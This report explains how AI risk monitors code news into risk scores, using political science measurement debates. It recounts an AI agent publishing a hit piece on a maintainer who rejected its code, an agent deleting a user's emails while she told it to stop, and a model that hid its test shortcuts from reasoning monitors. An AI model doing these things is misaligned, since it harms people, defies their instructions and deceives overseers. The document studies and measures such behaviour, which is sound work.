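# Coding news events into scored indicators of AI risk

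## How a news report becomes a risk score

AI risk monitors are projects that regularly collect public reports about artificial intelligence and turn them into counts, scores or warning levels. Their staff or software read news articles, social media posts and research papers, pick out those that describe the kind of event they track, and assign each event to a fixed category. Many also score each event, for instance by how much harm it did. Some combine the whole record into a single reading, which they offer to the public and governments as a sign of whether the danger from AI is growing.

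The vocabulary comes from political science, where researchers have built such measures for decades. The construct is what a measure is meant to capture, such as democracy, or the risk that people lose control of an AI system. The codebook contains the written rules for what counts as an event and which category or score it gets. A coder is the person or program that applies those rules to a report.

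Nobody can observe a risk directly, so a monitor has to work its way from reports to a reading. The full process has eight steps:

1. Define the construct and the events that count towards it.
2. Find reports of such events.
3. Remove duplicates, so that each event counts once.
4. Code each event: record who did what to whom, when and where, and assign a category.
5. Score it.
6. Combine the scores into a count or an index (a single number made from many).
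7. Correct for events that nobody reported and for growth in the use of AI.
8. Warn, if the result passes a threshold.

Some monitors stop after the fourth step and leave the rest to their users. An error at any step carries over into later steps, as the handling of one event from February 2026 shows.

### An AI agent attacks a maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, reviews pull requests, which are proposals from outsiders to change the code. According to the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2026), the trouble began when an account named crabby-rathbun on the code-hosting site GitHub submitted a minor speed improvement in response to an issue labelled as a good first task for newcomers. The account belonged to an AI agent that called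 itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets a language model act through computer accounts with little supervision.

Shambaugh closed the request. According to a story on the news site The Register, which the AI Incident Database keeps as *Report 6913* (2026), the reason was that the project wants contributions from people. The agent then replied with a link to a post on its own blog. The post, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh by name of gatekeeping and prejudice.

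In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts, Shambaugh said that he had written up the task himself so that beginners could learn from it, and that an agent would have wasted that effort. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. On 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica ran a story with quotations from Shambaugh that he had never written, and withdrew it two days later. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that an AI tool had made up the quotations.

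The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. The operator claimed to have sent it little more than five-to-ten-word replies, and denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. The file that set the agent's personality contained lines such as "Don't stand down" and "Call things out", but no instruction to harm anyone. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an AI.

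*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) gives the event 8 out of 9, higher than any other event in the study. The score came from the Loss of Control Observatory, a prototype monitor at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London.

### From the post to the warning

The Observatory looks for scheming, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. An AI system schemes when it works towards something its developer or user did not intend and conceals this. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, where only the concealment or only the misalignment is present. The attack on Shambaugh was public, and the agent itself posted the link, so they file the event under strategic misalignment, which is consistent with their rules. However, this means the top score in a dataset about scheming went to an event without clear concealment,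 and a reader who knows only the dataset's name will get the wrong idea.

This event was easy to find because it happened on a public site and the victim writes well and keeps a blog. The Observatory found it on X (formerly Twitter), where it searches for posts that mention AI together with scheming or alarm and include a screenshot or a link to a chat. Other monitors search other sources, and a search can miss an event or find it late. Later the same month, another OpenClaw agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, while she told it to stop. The Observatory found 112 credible posts about this on X within 17 days. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms, dates the event to 23 February in *Incident 1542* (2026), but its editors did not create the entry until 18 June.

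Six of the posts that the Observatory collected concerned matplotlib. Its software sorted them into two groups, because some posters stressed the retaliatory blog post and others stressed that the agent had resubmitted its code under a different persona. Without a manual check, one event would have counted as two. The AI Incident Database also has six reports on the event, all under *Incident 1373* (2026). Four of them are Shambaugh's own posts and a fifth is the Ars Technica retraction, so the number of reports overstates the amount of independent evidence. The invented quotations have a separate entry there and another, *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), in the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Treating them separately is defensible, since a second AI tool did a second kind of harm, but it means that one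 quarrel over a pull request has produced two incidents.

Small mistakes in wording can cause coding errors. According to the summary in *Incident 1373*, the agent published its attack on Shambaugh "after his GitHub pull request was closed", which wrongly implies that he submitted the code. A coder who relied on that sentence alone would reverse the central fact of the event, who did what to whom.

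The Observatory's scale runs from 0 to 9 and mainly rates how strong and credible the evidence of scheming-related behaviour is, although the upper levels also require more serious behaviour. Harm is rated on a separate scale. A well-documented minor incident therefore outranks a dramatic claim without proof. Only the matplotlib event, which involved a hostile blog post, scored 8. The same dataset includes a case from a lawsuit alleging that conversations with an OpenAI chatbot were linked to a murder-suicide. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call this a far more serious category of harm, but it scored 7 at most, so the scale should not be read as a measure of danger.

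The Observatory combines its scores by counting the distinct incidents that scored at least 5. The matplotlib event therefore adds as much to the total of 698 as each of the 516 incidents that scored exactly 5. A score of 5 allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility, so about three quarters of the total comes from the weakest cases the rules admit.

The monthly count rose almost fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026, which shows why counts need correction. The rise could be due to more capable models, wider use of agents, or a greater readiness to post about them, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate these causes. The choice of denominator can also reverse a trend. The OECD said on the front page of its monitor in May 2026 that AI incidents seemed to be getting more media attention but had fallen as a share of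 all AI news.

The last step turns a reading into a warning level. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy research organisation in the United States, proposes levels from 0 to 5. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed systems, which fits the matplotlib event reasonably well. The conditions for level 4 are widespread incidents, three or more warning signs in a single case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm. If all four must hold, the event leaves the world at level 2. If any one is enough, and if damage to one man's reputation can be measured, that damage might put the world at level 4. Two careful readers could therefore assign very different levels to the same event, which makes the threshold a poor basis for an emergency decision.

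### Reliability, validity and selection bias

Most of these failures are problems of reliability, validity or selection bias. Reliability is how consistently coders working separately, or one coder repeating the work, give the same report the same code. Validity is how well the score reflects the construct it is meant to measure. Selection bias is the error that arises when the recorded events differ systematically from all the events that happened.

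A measure can be reliable without being valid, because coders who share a codebook and a source also share their mistakes. The Observatory's coder is a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, and when it scored the same test posts three times, its scores agreed almost perfectly (0.98, where 1 is the maximum). That agreement doesn't show whether the agent acted alone. Under the codebook, the coder gives a 0 if a user deliberately engineered the behaviour, unless the AI went beyond what the user asked for. By Shambaugh's odds, there is a one in four chance that the operator was behind the attack or that no agent existed, and in that case the right score was probably at or near 0, even if every coder who read the posts agreed on 8. A valid but unreliable measure is much harder to achieve, because if coders' scores for the same post are scattered between 2 and 8, most of them must be wrong, whatever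 the right score is.

Selection bias remains even when every record is correct. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that people on X are more likely than the general public to work in technology, so the study's data probably contain too many coding agents and too few chatbots in clinics or schools. Employees bound by confidentiality may be unable to post at all. Monitors that rely on the news favor stories that are novel, emotional or deadly. Collecting more posts from X gives a more precise picture of what people there choose to share, but it doesn't correct the bias.

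### Three older traditions

Political scientists met all of these problems earlier, in three lines of work.

Conflict event data began in the 1960s, when coders for Charles McClelland's World Event/Interaction Survey (WEIS) read the New York Times and sorted the reported acts of governments into fixed categories. Edward Azar's Conflict and Peace Data Bank (COPDAB) rated such acts on a 15-point scale from full cooperation to war. Philip Schrodt's Kansas Event Data System (KEDS) automated the coding with a program that parsed the opening sentences of Reuters stories. The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, and the public database GDELT extended machine coding to many millions of records. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) relied on human researchers to code events.

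Democracy indices score countries instead of events. Polity rates a state's political institutions from −10 to +10, and the American organisation Freedom House has graded political rights and civil liberties every year since the 1970s. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of country experts detailed questions and combines their answers in a statistical model that adjusts for differences in how strictly they judge.

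Early-warning systems try to forecast crises. The Political Instability Task Force, which the US government set up in 1994, built models to identify countries at risk of civil war or state collapse about two years in advance. ViEWS, a Scandinavian research project, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead.

### The AI monitors now in operation

The AI monitors resemble these projects in different ways. The OECD's is the closest to machine-coded conflict data. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort news events into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* adds classifications, including a severity rating that covers 13 kinds of harm, to an existing collection. The *AI Safety Clock* from IMD, a business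 school in Switzerland, relies more on expert judgement and expresses the risk from uncontrolled artificial general intelligence as minutes to midnight. IST took its warning levels from the intelligence services, which use lists of agreed signs to watch for an attack.

| Monitor | Source material | Coder | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Reports sent in by the public and by specialists, many of them news stories | Human editors | A numbered page for each incident, with its reports |
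| MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker | 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database | Language models, with human spot-checks | Charts by risk, cause and severity of harm |
| OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News articles from around the world | Language models | A list with daily additions (about 15,355 entries in May 2026) and trend charts |
| Loss of Control Observatory of Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Posts on X with screenshots or chat links | A language model, with human review of the larger groups of posts | Scores from 0 to 9 and a count of incidents at 5 or above |
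| Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels | Experiments, academic research and incidents in deployed systems | The institute's analysts | Seven indicators and a scale from 0 to 5 |
| IMD's AI Safety Clock | More than 1,000 websites, 3,470 news feeds and expert reports | Software and expert judgement | Minutes to midnight |

These six are less independent of one another than the table suggests. MIT's tracker takes all its events from the AI Incident Database, so it misses any event the database misses. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also says that it has not yet completed a systematic validation of its classifications, and advises users to treat the trends as indicative. The clock draws on a very broad range of material, but the dashboard behind it is proprietary. In March 2026 IMD (2026) moved the hand two minutes forward, to 18 minutes before midnight, citing advances in language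 models, autonomous agents and military AI. Those developments are real, but outsiders cannot work out why they moved the hand two minutes rather than one or five.

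## Defining what an AI risk score measures

IMD's clock gives a number of minutes and the Loss of Control Observatory gives a number of incidents, and a newspaper could quote either as evidence that AI risk is rising. Nobody can check such a figure until its makers say what they mean by risk. Political scientists have long had the same difficulty with democracy, and the account of it that Adcock and Collier gave in *Measurement Validity* (2001) applies well to AI. They distinguish four levels:

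1. The background concept is everything that people mean by a word such as "democracy", including meanings that compete with one another.
2. The systematized concept is the particular meaning that a researcher or project adopts, usually with an explicit definition.
3. The indicator is the procedure for scoring or classifying cases.
4. The score is the result for a single case.

A monitor's construct is its systematized concept, and its codebook is the main part of its indicator. The scores are valid if they meaningfully capture the systematized concept. Adcock and Collier use the example of Mexico, where the long-governing party lost the presidency in 2000. Someone who objects to a democracy score of 5 out of 10 for Mexico before then may think the coders misapplied the definition, which is a complaint about measurement. Or they may think the definition leaves out something essential, which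 is a dispute about the concept that better coding won't settle.

### Five meanings of "AI risk"

As a background concept, "AI risk" has at least as many meanings as "democracy". It can mean the harm AI has already done, the capability of AI systems to do serious harm, the tendency of models to misbehave, the weakness of the safeguards around them, or public alarm.

The attack on Shambaugh would score differently on each measure. The harm was slight compared with a death or a serious injury. The capability was ordinary, since many language models can write a hostile blog post. The event is serious evidence of a tendency to misbehave if the agent acted without instruction, as Shambaugh thought likely. The safeguards were poor, because nobody read the post before it appeared, according to the operator. The event caused considerable alarm given that the dispute was about a charting library.

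Each meaning needs its own indicator, and each indicator can move for reasons that have nothing to do with the thing it stands for:

| Meaning of "AI risk" | A possible indicator | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Number of incidents in the news | More reporters covering AI |
| Dangerous capability | Scores on tests of dangerous skills | Test questions that leaked into the training data |
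| Tendency to misbehave | Share of test runs in which a model breaks its instructions | A model that behaves differently under test |
| Weak safeguards | Number of published ways around safety filters | More researchers looking for them |
| Public alarm | Share of people who tell pollsters they are worried | A change in the wording of the question |

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which sets out the OECD's definitions, treats risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. By that definition, none of capability, misbehaviour, weak safeguards, past harm and public alarm is risk by itself. Capability mostly affects how severe a future event could be, while misbehaviour and weak safeguards mostly affect its probability. Past harm is some evidence about both. Public alarm is a reaction to risk and may not match the size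 of the danger, but it is a reasonable thing to measure if the score is labelled as public alarm.

A monitor may reasonably choose any of these meanings. Adcock and Collier warn researchers not to treat the alternatives as self-evidently wrong, and ask them to justify their choice by the purpose of the work. For example, a court awarding compensation needs to know about harm, while a government deciding whether to allow a release needs to know about capability and safeguards. Adcock and Collier also ask researchers to go beyond a one-sentence definition and describe the parts of the concept and how it relates to similar concepts.

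A monitor can't sensibly leave the choice open and add up whatever it finds, because the five can move in opposite directions, for instance when a company releases a more capable model with better safeguards. If the total then stays flat, a reader cannot tell whether nothing happened or two large changes cancelled out.

### What democracy indices include and omit

Content validation checks whether an indicator covers every key element of its systematized concept and nothing outside it. Munck and Verkuilen (2002), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy*, found both omissions and extraneous elements in the leading democracy indices, often in the definition itself. Freedom House counts several features of a market economy towards its ratings, so researchers cannot use those ratings to test whether democracies tend to have free markets. Polity, like many other indices, omits participation,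 which was important in the political theorist Robert Dahl's account of democracy. Its scores therefore largely miss the extension of the vote to most adults in many countries over the 200 years its data cover.

Munck and Verkuilen recommend that researchers start with the concept, divide it into parts such as competition and participation, and only then choose variables for each part, rather than start with variables that seem useful and call the resulting checklist a definition. They also complain that scholars rarely test whether their measures are valid, and that scholars with the same intellectual biases may well make the same errors. They credit the makers of the indices for thinking about method, but conclude that even the best indices have important weaknesses.

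An indicator can omit part of a concept even when the concept is well defined. Adcock and Collier cite work by Pamela Paxton, who found that several prominent scholars included universal suffrage in their concept of democracy but measured only whether men could vote. When Paxton built an indicator that included women, the findings changed substantially.

Researchers disagree about how much a definition should include. In *Democracy and dictatorship revisited*, Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland (2010) defend a minimal definition of democracy as a regime that fills its governing offices through contested elections. They mainly argue that broad definitions make some findings true by definition. For example, if democracy is defined to require economic equality, finding that democracies distribute income more equally tells us nothing new. Supporters of broader definitions argue that elections alone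 leave out much of what people value in democracy, such as civil liberties or control over the army.

For a monitor, the case for narrow definitions seems stronger than the case for broad ones. A monitor can publish several narrow measures, and readers who want a broader picture can look at all of them, whereas readers who have only a broad measure usually can't separate it into its components.

The Observatory's dataset includes cases that don't fit its definition, such as the attack on Shambaugh, which was open misbehaviour. It also omits the cases that fit the definition best, because an AI system that successfully conceals its aims leaves users no evidence to post.

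### When indicators agree, and when they part

Convergent validation compares different indicators of the same concept, which ought to give similar results. Democracy indices agree about extreme cases such as Sweden and North Korea, but they disagree about places like Mexico and Botswana, where an index is more likely to be needed. Cheibub and colleagues report a correlation of −0.90 between Polity and Freedom House (negative because Freedom House gives free countries low numbers), which weakens to −0.67 when they leave out the countries at the extremes. Many researchers have treated the indices as interchangeable because the overall correlation is so strong.

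Two AI risk indicators that both rose between 2023 and 2026 will correlate even if one counts injuries and the other counts press releases, so a better test is whether they rise and fall in the same months. They also need separate sources. MIT's tracker takes its events from the AI Incident Database, so agreement between the two is not evidence that either is right.

The comparison should also include something the monitor is not supposed to measure. Adcock and Collier describe how the sociologist Kenneth Bollen showed that voter turnout correlates only weakly with measures of democracy, and concluded that turnout measures a different concept, political participation. A count of AI harm should likewise correlate more closely with other evidence of harm than with the volume of news about AI.

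Disagreement between two indicators can be more informative than agreement. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as shortcuts, where the model passes a task without properly doing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. By Google's figures, shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall did not mean that the model took fewer shortcuts.

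A monitor that counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have shown a large improvement. Detecting the problem would have required a second indicator, based on what the model did rather than what it wrote. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Any monitor that relies on chats in which a model admits what it did could fail in the same way, because a change in training could make admissions rarer and lower the count. Validating a monitor on last year's models may therefore provide little evidence of how well it works on this year's.

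### Political violence inside the Polity score

Construct validation, the last of Adcock and Collier's procedures, checks whether an indicator's scores support a causal claim that researchers already accept. (Psychologists now use "construct validity" for validity as a whole.) For example, many political scientists accept that democracies rarely fight one another. Zachary Elkins found strong support for this claim with a graded measure of democracy, but no statistically significant support with a measure that only divides countries into democracies and non-democracies. Adcock and Collier count this in favour of the graded measure.

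An indicator can also pass such a test because it was partly coded from the outcome it is tested against. Research in the *American Political Science Review* had found that anocracies, the regimes in the middle of the Polity scale, were more likely to suffer civil war than full democracies or full dictatorships. This was plausible, since a half-open regime might provoke opposition without being able to satisfy or suppress it. However, Vreeland (2008), in *The effect of political regime on civil war*, noticed that some of Polity's components included a category for "factional" competition, which an earlier codebook described as frequently violent and, in extreme cases, as including rival governments and civil war. Coders were therefore partly using civil war to decide which countries were anocracies.

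The weights in the Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users' Manual* show how this moves a score. Coders give each country up to 10 points for democracy and up to 10 for autocracy, and the Polity score is the democracy points minus the autocracy points. On the components for political participation:

- fully competitive politics earns 3 democracy points
- repressed politics earns 2 autocracy points, with 2 more if the state restricts who may take part
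- factional politics earns 1 democracy point, and an accompanying "sectarian" code adds 1 autocracy point, which cancels it.

Factional conflict moves a country's score towards the middle from either end of the scale. A country with the lowest possible score, −10, rises to −6 if only its participation codes change, from repressed and restricted to factional and sectarian, even though its ruler took power in the same way and faces no new constraint. The same codes lower a perfect democracy's score from 10 to 7. If central authority collapses completely, a version of the score intended for studies over time gives the country a 0, the midpoint. The manual's example is Lebanon between 1978 and 1986, when the government at times controlled only a few blocks of Beirut.

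When Vreeland removed the contaminated components from the index, the relationship between anocracy and civil war disappeared. Political violence was still associated with civil war, which is much less surprising. Polity's creators had already found a similar fault in their list of abrupt regime changes between 1955 and 1998, where violence had influenced which cases they selected. They replaced the selection rule with one based only on changes in how a state is governed.

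Polity's scores can still describe regimes, but they are poorly suited to explaining civil war unless the researcher first separates their components. *Democracy, Democratization, and Civil War*, a later study, does this with V-Dem's more detailed data. Bollen had given the general advice years before that "Distinct concepts should be treated distinctly," a line quoted in *Chasing the Wind*, an assessment of democracy in the Philippines.

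An AI risk index would repeat Polity's mistake if it counted alarmed coverage as risk. Suppose an index adds points for incidents and for articles with an alarmed tone. Many of those articles would be about public worry and proposed bills, so the index would correlate with both even in a year without incidents. A researcher could mistake this correlation for evidence that people respond sensibly to danger. The index could also drive itself upwards, because newspapers would report each rise in the index with alarm and the index would count those reports the following month.

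The tone of news coverage can affect a risk score without anyone intending it. Databases such as GDELT supply ready-made tone scores, which measure the sentiment of a text, as Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *MDAF*. The Observatory's scoring rules give no points for alarm, but its search terms include expressions of alarm, so an event that alarmed people is more likely to enter the dataset than an equally serious one that amused them. Outsiders can't check whether the tone of coverage affects the setting of IMD's clock.

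Alarm carries some information, because journalists often become alarmed when something has happened. In that case the monitor should code the event itself and publish any measure of alarm as a separate series.

### Drawing boundaries in a codebook

Coders need rules for the cases at the edge of a definition. Perset and Aranda, who drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm must be of at least one of these kinds:

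- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- damage to property, to a community or to the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, even if it has not harmed anyone. A serious incident involves harm such as a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society, possibly beyond its capacity to cope.

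The notes to the definitions settle many doubtful cases. Psychological harm counts as harm to health. Damage to a person's reputation falls under human rights, so the attack on Shambaugh is an incident. Damage to a company's reputation falls under property. The definitions also cover deliberate misuse. A near miss is a hazard rather than an incident, which is how Summer Yue's case would have been classified if she had stopped the agent before it deleted anything. Training a model on protected material can be an incident even before anyone uses the model.

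Other boundaries remain vague. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what is "serious", which probably helped governments agree on the text but makes their counts harder to compare. The word "plausibly" is a bigger problem. One coder may think it plausible that a new model with strong hacking skills will lead to a disrupted power grid, while another waits for an attempted attack. The word "circumstance" widens the category further by allowing hazards in which nothing has happened yet. An article in which an expert warns about a model could then be coded as a hazard, so the data would again include alarm. A codebook could prevent this by requiring each hazard to be based on something a system or its users did, not just on a warning.

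The definition covers all harm from AI, but the monitor measures only the part that reaches the press. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page explains that the monitor starts from incidents in the international media because many others never become public, and that those reported in the media and academic publications are probably a small subset of all incidents.

Codebooks also have to separate an action from talk about the action. PLOVER, a set of categories that political scientists use for event data, has explicit rules for this. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with Salaheddine Sidhoum, an Algerian human rights activist who went on hunger strike in prison. The strike itself is coded PROTEST, which counts as material conflict. The paper then varies the sentence. If Sidhoum only announces that he will begin a hunger strike, the code is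 THREATEN, which counts as verbal conflict. If he ends the strike after negotiations, the code is YIELD, which counts as material cooperation. All three sentences contain the words "hunger strike", so a coder who matched keywords would wrongly record the end of the strike as conflict.

News reports that an AI agent threatened to delete a user's files, deleted them, or stopped deleting them when told to are very different evidence about risk. The last is a sign that control worked. A safeguard that has been announced is also different from one in use, and companies often announce safeguards well before introducing them. Ma and colleagues, who code government policy, use five stages from pure intention to completed action. They warn that without such a distinction, researchers may treat symbolic statements as implemented policies. Making this mistake with AI safeguards would lower a risk score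 on the basis of press releases alone.

Some cases can't be decided, however good the rules are. Cheibub and colleagues count a country as a democracy only if power has changed hands under the electoral rules that brought the incumbent to office. When they wrote, Botswana had held eight multi-party elections since independence, and most observers thought them free and fair, but the same party had won every one. Nobody could know whether it would have accepted defeat. Cheibub and colleagues classify such countries as dictatorships and mark them with a separate variable, so that users can reclassify them or leave them out. In their data, 11.9% of country-years count as dictatorships on this ground alone. An AI monitor could treat the attack on Shambaugh in the same way, by setting a default score for events in which a human may have given the order and marking each one, so that users can recalculate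 the total without them.

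## Finding events in the news and counting each once

A monitor has to identify the events its codebook defines from the articles it collects. One event can produce hundreds of articles over several months, and one article can mention a dozen events or none. Conflict researchers have tried to identify distinct events in articles both almost entirely by machine and largely by hand, and their totals for the same places and years differ widely.

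### When reports are counted as events

GDELT collects and codes news automatically. According to a review in *Science* by Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016), such programs take one sentence at a time, find its subject, verb and object, and assign the action to a fixed category. If a sentence reports that the US secretary of state complained about Russia's support for Bashar al-Assad, the program records the US government, "disapprove" and the Russian government. A sentence taken out of its article often gives no sign that the event is old, so the program can record a battle mentioned in an anniversary article as a new one. GDELT's designers also did not build it to remove duplicates. Some users treated repetition as useful, reasoning that an event with many records is probably important.

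In May 2014 the American data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight used GDELT to argue that kidnapping in Nigeria was getting worse, but it mistook news reports for separate kidnappings. According to OpenNews' *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data*, it reported 2,285 kidnappings in the first four months of the year. These included 151 on the day in April when the armed group Boko Haram abducted 276 girls from a school in Chibok, in the north-east, all of them reports of that one abduction. The social scientist Erin Simpson pointed out on Twitter that the figures were counts of news stories, and that any trend in them had to allow for the enormous growth in the number of stories.

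FiveThirtyEight then divided the kidnapping records by all of GDELT's records for the same day. This corrects for growth in the news as a whole, but not for a surge of interest in one crime, so the result mainly measures what editors find newsworthy. A second article mapped the records and showed a cluster of kidnappings in the middle of Nigeria. OpenNews explains that this was the default location for stories that mentioned no place more precise than the country.

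On 16 May FiveThirtyEight added a correction to the second article, as Salon's *FiveThirtyEight issues brutally honest correction* (2014) reported. In the correction, reposted in Durusau's *Mapping Kidnappings in Nigeria (Updated)* (2014), FiveThirtyEight acknowledged that GDELT is "a repository of media reports, not discrete events". The mistake was evidently easy to make, since nine days earlier the GDELT Project's own *FiveThirtyEight Explores Nigerian Kidnapping Trends Using GDELT* (2014) had recommended the first article as a "great timeline analysis".

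### How many automatic records are real

Wang and colleagues measured how common such errors are by comparing four protest datasets. GDELT and ICEWS were fully automated. Coders at the non-profit MITRE Corporation compiled the Gold Standard Report by hand from Latin American and international newswires. The University of Illinois's SPEED combined software with human coders. Wang and colleagues expected the four counts to rise and fall together, though the totals could differ because the projects had different purposes.

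The counts were only weakly correlated. On average across Latin America, GDELT's correlation with the hand-coded data was 0.222 and that of ICEWS was 0.229, where 1 would be perfect. The two automatic datasets correlated with each other at only 0.317. SPEED and GDELT recorded a protest on the same day 17.2% of the time, and SPEED and ICEWS did so 10.3% of the time.

Agreement was better for weekly or monthly counts than for daily ones, and better in countries that often appear in the Western press, such as Brazil. It also improved during large surges, such as the Venezuelan protests of early 2014. Automatic counting can therefore show that a big wave of events is under way, but it is much less useful for rare, scattered events, such as most serious AI incidents today.

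In a second test, Wang and colleagues checked whether the recorded protests had happened. GDELT began linking to its sources in 2013, and 344,481 of its 431,549 protest records up to July 2014 had a valid link. After software removed duplicates, old stories and articles that were probably not about protests, 113,932 records remained. Only 49.5% of these referred to actual protests, and human coders who read 1,000 records found roughly the same share. After all the filtering, Wang and colleagues concluded that only 21% of the valid links indicated a true protest. ICEWS did better, with about 80% of its keyword-filtered records classified as protests, but it also contained duplicates.

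These figures are weak evidence of how well today's language models would do, since GDELT's software at the time matched words against dictionaries and a modern model can read the whole article. But some problems would have remained even if the software had read every article perfectly. GDELT kept adding news sources without fully documenting the changes, so a spike in recorded protests could have come from more protests or from more newspapers in the data.

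### Two sets of human rules

Human coders avoid many of these mistakes, but under different rules they can still produce very different accounts of the same war. UCDP's rules are strict. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines an event as a use of armed force by an organised actor, against another organised actor or civilians, that directly kills at least one person at a specific place and date. The dataset includes an event only if the fighting between that pair of actors, or the one actor's attacks on civilians, caused at least 25 deaths in some calendar year. Once a pair reaches that threshold, the dataset includes its events from all years since 1989, so a deadly year can add events to earlier, quieter years.

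UCDP's coders are full-time employees who typically follow the same countries for long periods. Each month they search the world's newswires for words such as "killed", "wounded" and "massacre" and enter candidate events. They consult local media, reports by human rights groups and social media accounts to settle doubtful cases. They also look for extra information when a few more deaths would bring a conflict over the threshold. This makes the list more complete, but it probably pushes more borderline conflicts into the dataset than out of it. Software runs more than 50 tests on the data, and only a human coder may change a record.

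ACLED covers disorder of any intensity, wherever it occurs, including protests, arrests and troop movements in which nobody dies. For Africa between 1997 and 2010, ACLED had 34,742 events and UCDP had 11,418, according to Eck's *In Data We Trust?*.

Much of that gap comes from scope, but some comes from how the datasets split events. If a newspaper reports that fighting took place in a region over the past three weeks, ACLED records 21 events, one for each day, while UCDP records one event with an uncertain date. ACLED also gives every event the same weight. It counts the Srebrenica massacre, which killed more than 8,000 people, as one event of violence against civilians, the same as a single killing by a sniper in Sarajevo. In Burundi, that category included a rebel raid on a livestock farm in which only 17 cows were reported killed.

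A dataset with a wider scope can still contain fewer events. In Algeria, UCDP had 2,371 events and ACLED, which has the wider scope, had only 798. The difference in definitions cannot explain this gap.

Eck also checked records against the source text that coders had copied into their notes. For Algeria in 1997, 52% of ACLED's events had at least one error, compared with 5% of UCDP's. For Burundi in 2000, the figures were 25% and 2%. Most of the errors were wrong locations, or exact locations where the report gave only a region. Duplicates were much rarer than in the automatic datasets. They made up 6% of ACLED's events and 1% of UCDP's for Algeria, and 2% of ACLED's and none of UCDP's for Burundi. Eck worked at Uppsala University, the home of UCDP, and checked only one year in each of two countries. ACLED may well have improved since. But the differences are large, and Eck gave both projects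 the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

In 2023, three researchers behind ACLED argued that UCDP's narrow rules leave violence uncounted. Their opening example was Mexico in 2021, where they counted 6,739 civilian deaths in ACLED and only 28 in UCDP. *Measurement Sophistry* (Öberg 2025), a reply by UCDP's director, points out that the 28 came from just one of UCDP's categories, deliberate attacks on civilians. UCDP had recorded almost 19,000 deaths in all in Mexico that year, more than twice as many as ACLED. It identified 110 of the dead as civilians and 262 as gang members, and coded the rest as unknown because the sources did not make clear who they were.

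So the narrower dataset had found more deaths, and the dispute was largely about how to code unidentified victims. UCDP's "unknown" category records that uncertainty, much as Cheibub and colleagues' separate variable does for countries like Botswana.

The Philippines is a better example for the ACLED researchers. In 2020 ACLED recorded more than 1,280 violent events there and UCDP recorded 157, mainly because ACLED includes killings of drug suspects by security forces and vigilantes. Öberg accepts that a wider definition brings in events outside UCDP's scope, but argues that they would only add noise for someone studying the causes of civil war. That is a good defence of UCDP's data for that purpose, but ACLED is the better source for a traveller or an aid agency that wants to know how dangerous the Philippines is.

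### How the OECD monitor finds its incidents

The OECD's monitor is automatic, like GDELT, but its software has to apply a written definition and merge duplicates. The OECD has used the following procedure since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into clusters. The monitor retrieves the clusters tagged with AI-related concepts, such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars.
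2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each cluster and discards those that seem unrelated to an incident or hazard. A larger model, GPT-4o, checks the remainder.
3. The models then classify every article in the cluster separately, and the most common label wins. If two of three articles describe a hazard, a cluster first labelled as an incident becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by the outlets' rank in their own countries.
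5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new cluster belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

About 1,000 AI-related clusters enter this process on an average day. The OECD gives two figures for how many are accepted as incidents or hazards, around 10 and around 30. The models therefore reject about 97% to 99% of clusters, so even a small error rate would matter. If 10 of the 1,000 clusters were real incidents or hazards, and the models found them all but wrongly accepted 1% of the others, about half of the new entries would be false.

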